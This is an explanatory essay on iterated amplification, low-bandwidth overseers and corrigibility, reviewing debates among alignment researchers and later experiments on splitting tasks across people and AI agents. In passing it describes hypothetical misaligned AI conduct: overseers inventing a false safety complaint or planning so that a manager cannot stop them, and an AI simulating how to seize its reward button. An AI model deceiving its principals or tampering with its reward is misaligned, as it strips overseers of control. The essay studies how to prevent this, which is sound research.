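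The difference shows up when the overseers decide whether to consult the manager. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the manager mainly wants to save money and a 20% chance that the manager mainly wants to avoid moving patients. Cancelling the lease is worth 10,000 to the manager in the first case and −30,000 in the second. Keeping it is worth 0 in both cases, and the delay from asking the manager is worth −200.

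| How the overseers treat [V] | Cancel now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| As a fixed goal of saving money | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| As a fixed mixture, 80% money and 20% patients | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| As a guess about what the manager wants | 2,000 | 7,800 |

If the overseers treat the goal as fixed, the manager's answer can't change which action is best, so asking only wastes 200. If they treat it as a guess, asking can prevent a costly mistake, because they can cancel the lease if the manager wants to save money and keep it otherwise. Asking and then acting on the answer is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 200 = 7,800 on average.

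The fixed mixture corresponds to a misunderstanding in the discussion. Wei Dai assumed that any description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, and that this would be enough to make overseers cautious. Christiano answered that the overseers must also represent the fact that [V] is supposed to be the user's values. If they treat the 80–20 mixture as the goal itself, they will cancel whatever the manager replies, so they again have no reason to ask.

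Christiano's question allows asking but doesn't guarantee it. If the delay cost more than 6,000, cancelling at once would look better. He therefore wanted overseers to check the steps of a plan as well as its result. An overseer who works backwards from a goal and arrives at "make sure this person can't stop me" should recognise that the step is bad.

Overseers would need the same care in every subquery. In Christiano's example of making toast, they should ask for the advantages and drawbacks of the fastest method, not just the method itself, and work these out while they devise it. At the clinic, the overseers looking for a cheap way out of the lease would then have to list the drawbacks of inventing a safety complaint before anyone recommended it. Christiano expected these extra checks to require a larger tree, but hoped they would add little to the computation needed to run the distilled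 model.

### Can anyone write it clearly?

In his essay, Christiano had described the faulty pair of questions without saying what to ask instead. Wei Dai and Saunders misunderstood the passage, and Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. Christiano agreed that it was confusing. He added that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible, and that people had probably misunderstood his replacement question as well.

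Red-teaming could expose unclear wording, because testers can ask overseers to apply a manual entry and see whether they do what its author meant. It can't help much if the author doesn't know what the right behaviour is. Saunders listed defining corrigibility more clearly among the problems people must solve before using low-bandwidth overseers, because without a clearer definition they can't judge whether a way of splitting tasks is corrigible.

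Some entries need less theory because they only rule something out. Saunders mentioned the universal prior, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. An untrained overseer might think it a good idea to use this method, but would know not to after reading an analysis of what it would involve.

Another participant doubted that a group of low-bandwidth overseers would recognise actions that anyone who saw the whole action would find deceptive. Saunders replied with the case of an AI that decides to punch its user. The AI might have misjudged the importance of many different considerations, or it might have simulated the future and found that a punch would let it seize the button that controls its reward. He thought people had a better chance of preventing the plan to seize the button, because they might trace the decision back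 to the simulation or forbid such simulations from the start.

The same participant suggested a test in which a malicious expert recommends deceptive actions and the overseers must catch every one without seeing the context. Saunders found the idea interesting but knew of no plans to try it.

### Are the overseers just transistors?

Wei Dai doubted that overseers with such a manual would contribute anything of their own. To help them find ambiguities in a request, the manual would have to explain how to build a model of the user and detect errors in that model. The overseers couldn't rely on their own sense of what people mean, because they would never see enough of the request. They would be "human transistors", as in his translation example. Anyone who could write the manual could also program a computer to do the same work.

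Saunders and Christiano defended the use of people in different ways. Christiano mainly argued that amplification with distillation can make a very slow procedure competitive.

Saunders described a method for finding the meaning of a sentence that shows how slow such a procedure can be. An overseer sees one word of the sentence, with pointers in place of the text before and after it. They list the word's meanings and ask other overseers to consider the sentence with each one. For "still", the list might include "motionless", "even now" and "equipment for making whisky". If every word in a twenty-word sentence has five meanings, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Nobody could check them all, but a model trained on shorter phrases might learn to find the plausible ones.

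This justifies writing down a slow method, but not having people carry it out. A program with a dictionary could produce the same list of meanings as a person at every step. Christiano accepted that an algorithm could then replace the human from the beginning, and he put the chance of that situation at about 50%, if iterated amplification works at all.

Christiano and Wei Dai still disagreed about whether amplification would be the best way to speed the algorithm up. Wei Dai noted that many problems have approximation methods designed for them. Christiano thought such a method was unlikely to be competitive, because to compete it would have to draw on the power of whatever learning technique the unaligned systems used.

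### What the dictionary leaves out

Christiano also answered that people who see very little can still express more than hand-written code can. Saunders similarly argued that, in a world without dictionaries, preparing a person to list the meanings of a word would take much less work than producing a dictionary. He acknowledged that instructions in ordinary language are harder to verify than a formal algorithm.

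Wei Dai was not satisfied, because dictionaries exist and would not be very expensive to produce if they didn't. He seems to be right about single words. At half an hour per entry, one person could define 10,000 words in about two and a half working years.

Christiano replied that the overseers could do the same with grammatical phrases of up to ten words, which no dictionary covers. An English speaker can explain almost any of these phrases on request, but writing out even 10⁸ of them, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 400 working years.

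One of Christiano's sample queries asks for a plausible meaning of "something you design for the present". His answer describes a thing that the person addressed regularly designs, for use at the time they design it. Another overseer might add that "the present" could be a gift. The instructions would explain how to write a meaning using pointers and what makes an answer good, but the overseer would supply the knowledge of English. Another query asks for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, and Christiano's answer is that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. Nobody writing a manual would have to think of that fact beforehand.

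The comparison to a transistor doesn't fit these overseers, because a transistor does only what its designer arranged. It fits better for knowledge that people can use only when they see a whole task, and neither short phrases nor a manual would restore that knowledge. Overseers who contribute more of their own knowledge may also be easier to attack, since ten words of English fit within Christiano's safer limit of 10⁸ only if the text is very predictable.

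Hand-written code used to be the only alternative to a human overseer. A language model can now also list the meanings of a short phrase, though developers would first have to search for inputs that make it fail.

Saunders thought a manual could be less than a complete program for another reason, which was that it might cover only the actions overseers must avoid and let them judge for themselves how to do the task well. Wei Dai asked how this would help someone who doesn't know how to find an ambiguity. Saunders replied that he was using "corrigible" in Christiano's sense, in which the aim is to avoid dangerous kinds of search. A manual containing only prohibitions might therefore stop overseers from hiding a plan from the manager, but still let them send Friday's patients to the wrong site.

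### What people must work out first

If overseers depend on a manual, the people who write it must first work out the explicit reasoning that the AI will learn, and Saunders included philosophy in this work. Overseers who handle well-defined tasks safely might still give bad answers to difficult philosophical questions, so the people preparing them would need to understand metaphilosophy, the study of how to answer such questions. One such question is which decision theory, or general account of how to choose well, is right. Saunders imagined people designing a procedure, far too large to run directly, that would produce standards for judging decision theories, a range of candidates, and a starting estimate of how likely each is to be right. He was somewhat hopeful because describing how to find the right theory may be easier than describing the theory.

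High-bandwidth overseers could use their own judgment for more of this when a case arises. Suppose the scanner's supplier threatens to stop all repairs unless the clinic signs a ten-year lease by Friday. A high-bandwidth overseer can read the letter, check the contract, recall the supplier's earlier bluffs and consider whether giving in would invite more threats. A low-bandwidth overseer might see only "[sender] will do [harm] unless we accept [demand]". Someone must have worked out beforehand how that overseer should judge whether a threat is credible, weigh the effect on future threats, and decide when to involve the manager.

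Saunders thought such judgment was more likely to be good enough if strange cases didn't come up. Relying on it would replace some hard philosophical problems with difficult machine learning problems. It would also leave the overseer exposed to whatever the letter contained.

Christiano expected to need less theory in advance than this suggests. Wei Dai asked him whether people would have to develop a theory of value before training, whether the amplified system would develop one before learning what its user values, or whether overseers would improvise. Christiano answered that they would improvise. He compared the system to people, who manage with informal ideas of what they value and make those ideas more precise over time. An overseer might record that in situations like [x] the user mostly cares about [y], but that this could change if the system were able to influence [z].

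Wei Dai also thought that moving the thinking into a manual would lose part of the original appeal of learning from humans, which was that sensible people might cope with problems that nobody had foreseen. If overseers mostly apply a manual, researchers again have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system.

Saunders agreed to some extent. A person can notice a misspelling in a query and still answer correctly where a lookup table would fail, but a low-bandwidth overseer sees few mistakes that they could correct this way. He thought researchers could also make up for some gaps by adding misspelled versions of every query to a table, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong. This might be easier than solving each problem with a short formal theory, but they would still need some way to correct every kind of mistake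 that could arise in the reasoning.

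## Can many restricted overseers together reach strong performance?

Overseers can use a manual to avoid known mistakes, but that doesn't show that they can solve hard problems together. They might get stuck, or need so much computation that nobody would choose them over an unaligned system. To succeed, the group must be able to do the work, do it in steps that keep the user in control, and do it in a way that a model can learn efficiently.

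### Why computing power proves little

Overseers with outside storage can run any computer program with almost no ability of their own. In 1962, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with seven internal states and four symbols, which can run any program encoded on its tape. An overseer acting as this machine sees one state and one symbol, then replies with a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. There are only 7 × 4 = 28 possible inputs, compared with 200 in the column-addition example.

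Suppose the tape holds a program that finds the cheapest way out of the scanner lease. If someone replaces it with a program that robs the clinic, the overseers still see messages like "state 3, symbol 1" and give the same replies. The program determines what happens to the clinic, regardless of the overseers' good intentions.

Yudkowsky feared that Christiano's proposal would work like this. He had asked what the group would look like before distillation, and Christiano described people who each work for a single day, pass on one another's phone numbers, and don't know the overall picture. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which an English speaker answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person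 inside couldn't use it to order the meal they want. Yudkowsky argued that an overseer's good intentions likewise affect only what the overseer understands. He thought that letting overseers break the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when breaking a rule would do good.

Christiano replied that a group becomes unaligned because of particular kinds of search for actions, not just because its members work on small pieces. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no dangerous search, combine them in ways that make them more able without adding such search, and repeat. The 28-row table could not meet this condition, because overseers need messages with enough meaning to recognise a bad step, and an overseer who sees "state 3, symbol 1" can't tell what kind of search the program is doing.

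### Can the group keep improving?

Christiano called overseers universal if enough copies could reach any level of reasoning ability. A universal group could still fail for lack of knowledge, even at tasks one person can do, such as translating from French.

If low-bandwidth overseers are universal, the queries they can answer form what Christiano called a core for reasoning. People could record the human's answer to each query in a table, and a system that used it enough times could reason at any level of sophistication. Christiano pointed out that if humans are universal, some core must exist, because it could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. The difficulty is finding a core small enough to check for attacks.

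Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that chooses a move in Go and improves the choice somewhat if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to produce the result of 100 steps directly, run that network for another 200 steps, and so on. But if the original stops improving after 1,000 steps, its successors will reach the same level sooner and never pass it. Go programs such as AlphaGo can keep improving because the rules determine who won, whereas this network has only its own evaluations of its moves. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the thing it amplifies could become very smart by thinking for long enough.

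Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

Yudkowsky also proposed a test involving agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop working for good. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. Acceleration is a familiar example of a second derivative, but he thought no analogy could explain this method well enough for someone who doesn't understand calculus to use it in a design. He expected the agents to succeed only by running a program they didn't understand.

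This test is harder for low-bandwidth overseers because they would never see even a page of the algebra textbook. They could keep partial results in shared storage, as in Zhu's rocket example, but would still need to recognise which results belong together.

Christiano's optimism came partly from a game in which one person names a task that seems hard to divide and the other suggests a way to divide it. The first person can then choose the hardest of the new subtasks. He had played it enough that it seemed "very hard to get stuck". This is weak evidence, because suggesting the next split is much easier than carrying out the whole tree of subtasks. He accepted that experiments would be more convincing. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought researchers could try tasks that looked even harder to him. He wasn't sure which tasks Yudkowsky would consider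 harder.

### An explicit core or a messy one

Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core that people understand, and otherwise it would use a messy core learned from humans. With an explicit core, researchers could write down the queries and explain why the answers are enough. With a messy one, they would collect people's answers to short queries, such as which facts relate humans, age and the ocean, without knowing exactly which answers the system needs. Christiano expected an explicit core to make amplification much easier to analyse and perhaps to verify.

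He thought theorists should look for this core. If research like that done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proved useful, he expected it to produce a core for reasoning rather than a complete recipe for advanced AI. Developers could then combine the core with amplification to build a competitive system. He thought the core was more likely to describe how people try to answer questions such as which decision theory is right than to contain the answers, so that the system could work on those questions later.

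In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano said that this made decision theory and most of MIRI's other work a poor approach to the problem. He said Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had explicitly rejected this view. Wei Dai had criticised MIRI for similar reasons but found its choice understandable. MIRI hoped to build an AI for limited tasks, use it to stabilise the world, and then solve the remaining problems at leisure. As Dai understood the plan, it required MIRI to overtake mainstream AI, so a method that could at best keep up with it would not be enough.

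Christiano hoped for significant progress towards a core before anyone had very powerful AI. The core might be an explicit theory, or the way one particular person answers queries, which researchers could then study. He saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the "pure" version of his approach. A "messy" version might still work, but researchers would struggle to know in advance, because they couldn't easily predict whether the pure version's problems would be serious in practice. Even with a good core, a system's values might still drift while it thinks.

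### Skills that are harder to learn than the task

A tree of overseers can do things that no trained model could learn. For example, HCH could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play and giving each position to a different overseer. Nobody could run that tree, and a model trained by iterated amplification could not learn to reproduce its answers perfectly.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019) describes the training problem as a series of task sets, T₀ to T_N, each harder for humans than the one before. People can show a model how to do the easy tasks or score its attempts, but they can't do either at a superhuman level, so developers have to build up from the easy tasks. The procedure resembles AlphaZero's, with a learned model of human reasoning steps in place of the rules of the game.

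This order reflects how hard the tasks are for humans, and it may be different for machines. In Wei Dai's translation example, linguistics may be harder for a model to learn than translation. He concluded that overseers could be universal and still not competitive. The best unaligned systems at any time have skills that machine learning can only just produce, so a method that requires learning harder skills first will fall behind.

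For example, if learning linguistics takes as much effort as learning to translate between two languages, it doubles the total effort. Christiano had said he would be pessimistic about a fixed overhead of that size. But if the same knowledge of linguistics can be used for 100 pairs of languages, the overhead falls to 1% for each pair.

Christiano accepted that this restriction applies to iterated amplification in general. Without it, he said, the problem would be mostly trivial, because people inside HCH could do all the research needed to build an aligned AI and then leave the decisions to that AI.

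Wei Dai then suggested that predicting some property of a molecule might be a problem for restricted overseers. If the overseers know quantum mechanics, one of their subtasks might be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder for a model to learn than predicting the property directly. If they don't know quantum mechanics, they would have to discover it first, which seems harder still. The overseers could not always demonstrate the work for a model to copy, so he thought they might only be able to score its predictions.

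Christiano replied that the overseers needed to find whatever structure lets an ordinary learning system make the prediction, and that they didn't have to use quantum mechanics to do so. In some cases this would be a rule with no identifiable structure, like the circuit in his sealed box.

Wei Dai asked why the overseers should look for such rules inside the tree. Developers would have to worry about the rules' safety there, and again when they distilled the group into a model. He suggested that overseers could train a separate model on measurements of molecules, check it with whatever tools they had, and make it available in the next round. At the clinic, an overseer could ask such a model "will [scanner] fail this week?" and get a yes or no without reading any maintenance records.

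Christiano agreed that the final method probably wouldn't do this work in two places. He thought it might end up as Wei Dai described, but expected there were more natural ways to combine the parts. Either way, a separate model doesn't remove the need for capable overseers, because the group would probably have to reproduce or verify most of the model's thinking for overseers to judge its answers properly.

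### Rules that work for no known reason

Christiano thought a rule that nobody understands would be unsafe mainly if it chose actions to bring about some result. A rule like that must have some internal structure, so overseers would have something to look for. He didn't show that overseers could find the structure, and low-bandwidth overseers would have to search for it in small pieces.

A rule can also cause harm without being directed at any goal. Christiano imagined a system that notices that pressing certain buttons tends to produce good results but can't learn why. If it presses them after considering everything it knows, he would still call it aligned, since a well-meaning human assistant might do the same.

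Whether this ends well depends on what the system can notice and understand. If a plan gets a high score because it kills someone, the system has to notice the killing, understand that it is bad or at least worth checking, and know what people mean when they object. Christiano thought researchers could probably test some of these abilities, and that in some situations the system would lack them. He left such failures out of his research because he saw no clever design that would avoid them and stay competitive. They could also arise with a human assistant, and he had little reason to think they were worse than other mistakes.

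They may be a larger problem for low-bandwidth overseers, because noticing depends on what someone thinks to ask. An overseer who reads "[plan] has the highest score" won't learn that the plan is lethal unless another query asks about its effects on people.

Wei Dai also saw that the proposal could become untestable. If its supporters assume that the group can learn to do science, they can answer any failure by saying that the group will invent the tools it lacks. Christiano didn't want to rely on that assumption, since ordinary learning systems acquire skills without doing science, and he wanted the group to use the same mechanism. Wei Dai asked how the group would find that mechanism, because Christiano had called searching for trees that perform well "scary business". Christiano answered that some trial and error was unavoidable, and that developers should be careful with it and try to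 use little.

### Learning from a broken vase

A competitive system also has to learn from its mistakes. A neural network learns by adjusting its connections after an error, but the human's way of answering is fixed during amplification. The group can still learn by adding facts to a shared store. For example, after breaking a vase, it can record that vases are breakable.

The hard part is working out which fact was missing, because no overseer saw the whole decision. Saunders first suggested giving the group a task such as "update [background knowledge] after receiving [feedback]". Wei Dai replied that this didn't explain how the group would find the part that needed to change. Backpropagation automatically finds what to change in a neural network.

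Saunders then proposed working back down the tree from the corrected answer. Wei Dai objected that the replies might all be right and the overseer who combined them might have made the mistake. Saunders suggested also keeping the instructions for every step in the shared store, so that the group could correct an overseer's method the same way it would a missing fact.

Wei Dai also worried that correcting every part of the tree would take exponential time. Saunders answered that one pass would take about as long as the original run, though the group might need several passes.

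Choosing a correction is harder when several would work, as when the group has picked the wrong meaning of a sentence. Training can adjust every part of a neural network slightly and test whether the next pass is better, but overseers often deal with facts and instructions that they can't change slightly. With 20 steps and two possible corrections for each, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Saunders hoped that overseers who understood a step could rule out most of its bad corrections and avoid this growth in combinations.

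Christiano preferred to rely on stored past experience. He wanted the group, given unlimited computation, to make fewer errors than an ordinary learning system, so that it would not need to copy that system's method of correcting itself. The group could keep all its experience or use amplification to update a short summary.

Saunders thought this left the original problem unsolved. If the store keeps everything, a tree of 1,111,111 overseers who each check 10,000 records would make about 11 billion checks per task. A summary would be faster to use, but to write it the group has to know which facts matter to which decisions. Saunders suggested that developers decide in advance what information could influence each decision, and let overseers revise it after mistakes. The information could be sentences such as "vases are breakable", which people can check more easily than the connections in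 a neural network.

### Would some abilities fall behind?

The group could also become very good at some kinds of work and stay poor at others. Wei Dai pointed out that both the tree and the trained model must handle a skill well. The system will be bad at a task that overseers can't divide, even if a model could learn it, and at a task whose pieces no model can learn.

He also expected the system to depend on different abilities over time. At first it would use skills that the human knows or can improvise, such as a rough way of learning what the user values. Later it would have to develop better versions itself. Early success might therefore be weak evidence of later performance. The system could make its way of learning values worse, or improve it too slowly compared with its other abilities, without detecting the problem.

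Christiano saw no particular change between the short run and the long run, since people also start with informal ideas and improve them over time. He added that if Wei Dai counted each of these as a separate risk, there would be thousands, one for each important human ability that might not carry over to machines. His examples included negotiating treaties, making laws and anticipating problems five years ahead.

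Wei Dai thought the number was much smaller, because one general method could replace many human abilities. Planning from consequences, for example, might cover lawmaking, governing and forecasting. But the system would need to understand values to plan well, and a good way of answering philosophical questions to improve that understanding. A weakness in either could affect many other abilities.

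Christiano accepted that his approach might lead to a world where moral progress fell behind other kinds of progress because nobody could automate it. He wanted an AI that could discuss this danger sensibly with people and act reasonably given its limits. A system could meet that standard and still be less useful than an unaligned competitor, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that anyone would use the system.

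### Later verdicts

In a later exchange, Wei Dai asked another alignment researcher whether his plan assumed a high-bandwidth overseer. The researcher replied that a low-bandwidth overseer "seems unlikely to be competitive to me", though he said it would be nice if it worked. He thought developers would probably have to deal with strange, harmful inputs in another way, such as "filtered-HCH". Wei Dai asked whether Christiano agreed, since he remembered Christiano being about 50–50 between the two kinds of overseer.

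The researcher gave no detailed argument for his verdict, but his plan shows what he preferred. The amplified system would inspect successive versions of the model during training and check that it could understand how they worked. If a version gave answers that people liked, the inspection could help rule out that it was tricking them. He also expected humans to drop out fairly early, once the model had learned to divide tasks. Copies of the model would then consult one another.

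His plan relies on training being gradual enough that an earlier model, with help, can oversee the current one. Wei Dai doubted this, because people can sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and jump straight there, and a future training method might do the same. The researcher also said it was "still a very open question" how to catch every possible attack.

In November 2025, the post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* linked to *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, where Wei Dai had made his objection more than seven years earlier.

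Language models have also made the cycle of amplification and distillation easier to try. Developers can ask a model to reason about a question at length, then train it on the conclusion so that it learns to give the answer directly. One commentator compared this to asking simulated humans to think about a problem and training a new model on what they decide. He saw it as a chance for sceptics to check whether the model stops improving or becomes unaligned. The method does not limit what the model reads while it reasons, so its successes would be evidence for high-bandwidth overseers but would not test low-bandwidth ones.

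## What happened when people and models worked with a narrow view?

Since 2018, researchers have tested how well people and language models work when each sees only part of a task. Groups usually did well if someone had worked out beforehand what each worker needed to know, but did worse if the workers had to find this out as they went along.

### Ten minutes on a programming problem

Ought, a research organisation, ran some of the earliest of these experiments with human volunteers. It built two web apps for them (Ought, 2018). In Mosaic, people answered a question by splitting it into subquestions, much as they would in HCH. Relay imposed no such structure, because Ought wanted to see how people would divide the work themselves.

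*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) described games that ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. One puzzle is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem, study the notes and code that earlier players had left, and add something useful. Then a player who had never seen the work took over.

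The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, so many chains stopped before one person would have been sure to finish. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the chains with people working alone, and concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

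The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end and probably kept them from getting the answer. A player would have had to understand both the problem and a large program within ten minutes to find it. Another group tried 13 times to solve a problem called "A Scoop of Blancmange" and came within 0.00000001 of the right answer.

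One player later recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and some spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

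Relay players were closer to high-bandwidth than low-bandwidth overseers, because they could read anything they had time for. Low-bandwidth overseers would have the same difficulty finding the next step, and couldn't read the notes to look for it. But a chain of volunteers is a poor model of an amplified group. A player could not send ten questions to ten assistants, and everyone depended on the same document, so one person's mistake affected everyone after them.

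### Judging a film review in pieces

In a later experiment, each person saw much less. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review that none of them had read. Saunders was one of the researchers.

An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, at most about 600 characters, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. The group accepted the claim only if every step passed.

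When judges saw a claim with no argument, they guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims. With two-layer arguments, the group accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so its overall accuracy was 69%.

That figure overstates the benefit, because Ought decided how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results. The same method gave 55% accuracy even with judges who had seen no evidence. Combining the estimates differently reduced the accuracy of the two-layer arguments to 55%. The experts had also chosen claims that suited short arguments. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that people who each have a narrow view can together catch a false claim, but no reliable estimate of how often they do.

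Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults. For instance, one character had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered across the review, so the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed the claim was false.

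In another case, the judges missed a gap between the steps. The claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could see the error but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

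True claims failed for similar reasons. A critic can praise a film through a paragraph of description without stating in any one sentence that it is good. Wei Dai had predicted this kind of loss.

Ought hoped that larger trees of claims would solve some of these problems, but larger trees would also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument. Suppose every step must pass, and judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, with independent errors. A sound argument with four steps would then pass 81% of the time, and one with 100 steps would pass less than 1% of the time. Large trees would therefore need much more reliable judgments under this rule, and Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

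### Letting debaters choose what the judge sees

Someone who has seen everything can help a judge who has not by choosing what to show the judge. Christiano's game about the contents of a picture worked this way. He credited the idea to Geoffrey Irving, who was studying debate between AI systems.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei tested a simple version of debate with handwritten digits. Two programs each proposed a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, which had to choose between their answers. The third program judged more accurately than when it saw the same number of pixels chosen at random. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Both human and model judges answered more accurately with a debate than without one.

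These judges had little direct evidence, but in the story debates they read long arguments from the debaters. Ought had pointed out that a debate judge usually reads all the arguments before choosing a winner, while each judge in its film-review experiment saw a single step. Debate can therefore make up for evidence the judge hasn't seen, but it doesn't protect the judge from a persuasive debater.

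### Training a model on small steps

The film-review judges had to work out what short pieces of text meant. Experiments with explicit methods avoided this difficulty. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small computing problems, using a hand-written program as the overseer.

In one problem, the model received a list of where a shuffle moves each of 64 items, and had to say where a particular item would be after repeating the shuffle up to 64 times. To find where item 5 ends up after eight shuffles, an overseer can ask where it will be after four. If the answer is position 40, the overseer then asks where an item at position 40 will be after another four. The overseer only needs to see the question and the two replies, not the list.

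The trained model did see the whole list, and it learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. Producing the answers from subquestions took about twice as much computation per question. A second model, which learned to divide questions into subquestions and combine the answers, needed tens of thousands of examples, while learning to answer the questions directly took tens of millions.

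The experiment shows that amplification and distillation can work together when people know how to divide the task. Christiano and colleagues cautioned that it doesn't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would divide them.

Later language models could work in steps without special training. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, arithmetic expressions with brackets inside brackets. At one level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. At three levels, the figures were 17% and 1.6%. Even when it worked in steps, the model usually failed on the harder expressions, because one mistake anywhere could make the answer wrong.

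### A million moves with a given strategy

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to overcome this build-up of errors, and their system solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Each call gave the model a fixed description of the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which a program passed to the next call. No call included the full million-move solution.

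A single model that tries to write out the whole solution does well with up to five or six disks but almost always fails with more. When each call to the model made only one move, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

Small steps also made it cheaper to correct mistakes. If a call makes m moves, each right with probability p, the whole sequence is right with probability pᵐ. Most votes for a long sequence therefore contain a mistake, and it takes many attempts before enough correct sequences agree. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, giving each call m moves instead of one multiplies the total cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. If p is 99%, the total cost is 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

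This is good evidence that a group can carry out a very long task even if each worker sees little of it. It doesn't show that the group could have found the method, because people had chosen the size of the steps and decided what each call needed to know, and every prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues described this as testing execution without insight. They noted that there might be no suitable way to divide some important problems, or none that anyone could find with reasonable resources.

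They also had models divide the task themselves. Some models proposed ways to split a long multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest problems. The early results were promising, but long multiplication is a much easier test than advising a clinic about its lease, because it has a method that schoolchildren learn. Meyerson and colleagues suggested that narrow roles could make a system easier to audit and control, though they did not test their system against an attack.

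### Do teams of AI agents beat one agent?

Developers now use teams of AI agents for open-ended work such as research and programming. One agent usually assigns parts of a task to subagents, which see only the information it sends them and whatever they find themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of working steps.

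On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. The team's agents could search different sources at the same time, while a single agent searched them in turn and explored each less thoroughly. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, while every kind of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Teams did worst when their members worked independently and their answers were joined without being compared.

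A narrow view may not have caused the Minecraft result, although the result seems to support Wei Dai's worry. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished the job. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. The second agent's work was pointless because every agent could already see the inventory. The team used part of its fixed budget on messages about a task that was too short to be worth dividing.

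Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They compared a single agent with three existing methods for running teams and with a method of their own, which creates a subagent only where the task seems to divide cleanly. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI:

| Task | Single agent | Three existing team methods | Yuan and colleagues' method |
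|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a computer's command line | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a whole software project | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

The single agent was best at the two kinds of computer work. Most of the teams were better at research and everyday tasks.

The results also count against Kim and colleagues' general rule that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above 45%. Yuan and colleagues found a gain of 12 points on everyday tasks where a single agent already scored 62%. The structure of the task may therefore be a better guide to whether adding agents will help than a single agent's score.

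### When does a task divide cleanly?

Yuan and colleagues explained the difference by looking at which steps of a task depend on which. In a drawing of the task, each step is a dot, and a line connects two dots if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one. A line is a "bridge" if removing it would split the drawing into two separate parts. When a task has a bridge, two agents can each do one part, and only one result has to pass between them.

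Column addition is an ideal case because only the carry passes from the units column to the tens column. A software project is often much harder to divide. A change to how one part stores dates might affect the search page, the invoices and the reminders, so a worker on any of these may need to know about many earlier decisions.

Dividing a task at a bridge also reduces how much agents have to read. If a single agent takes 100 steps and rereads every earlier step each time, it rereads 4,950 steps in total. Two agents who take 50 steps each reread 1,225 apiece. If the second agent also rereads the first agent's single result at each step, that adds 50, for a total of 2,500.

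This calculation assumes that someone knows where the bridges are. An agent has to divide the work before seeing how the later steps turn out, so it must guess. Low-bandwidth overseers would have to make the same guess with much less information.

A task can be divided well among workers even if its steps must be done in order. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle depends on the one before, but the next worker only needs to know where the disks are. Problems arise when a worker needs information that the message leaves out, such as the activists' age in the film review.

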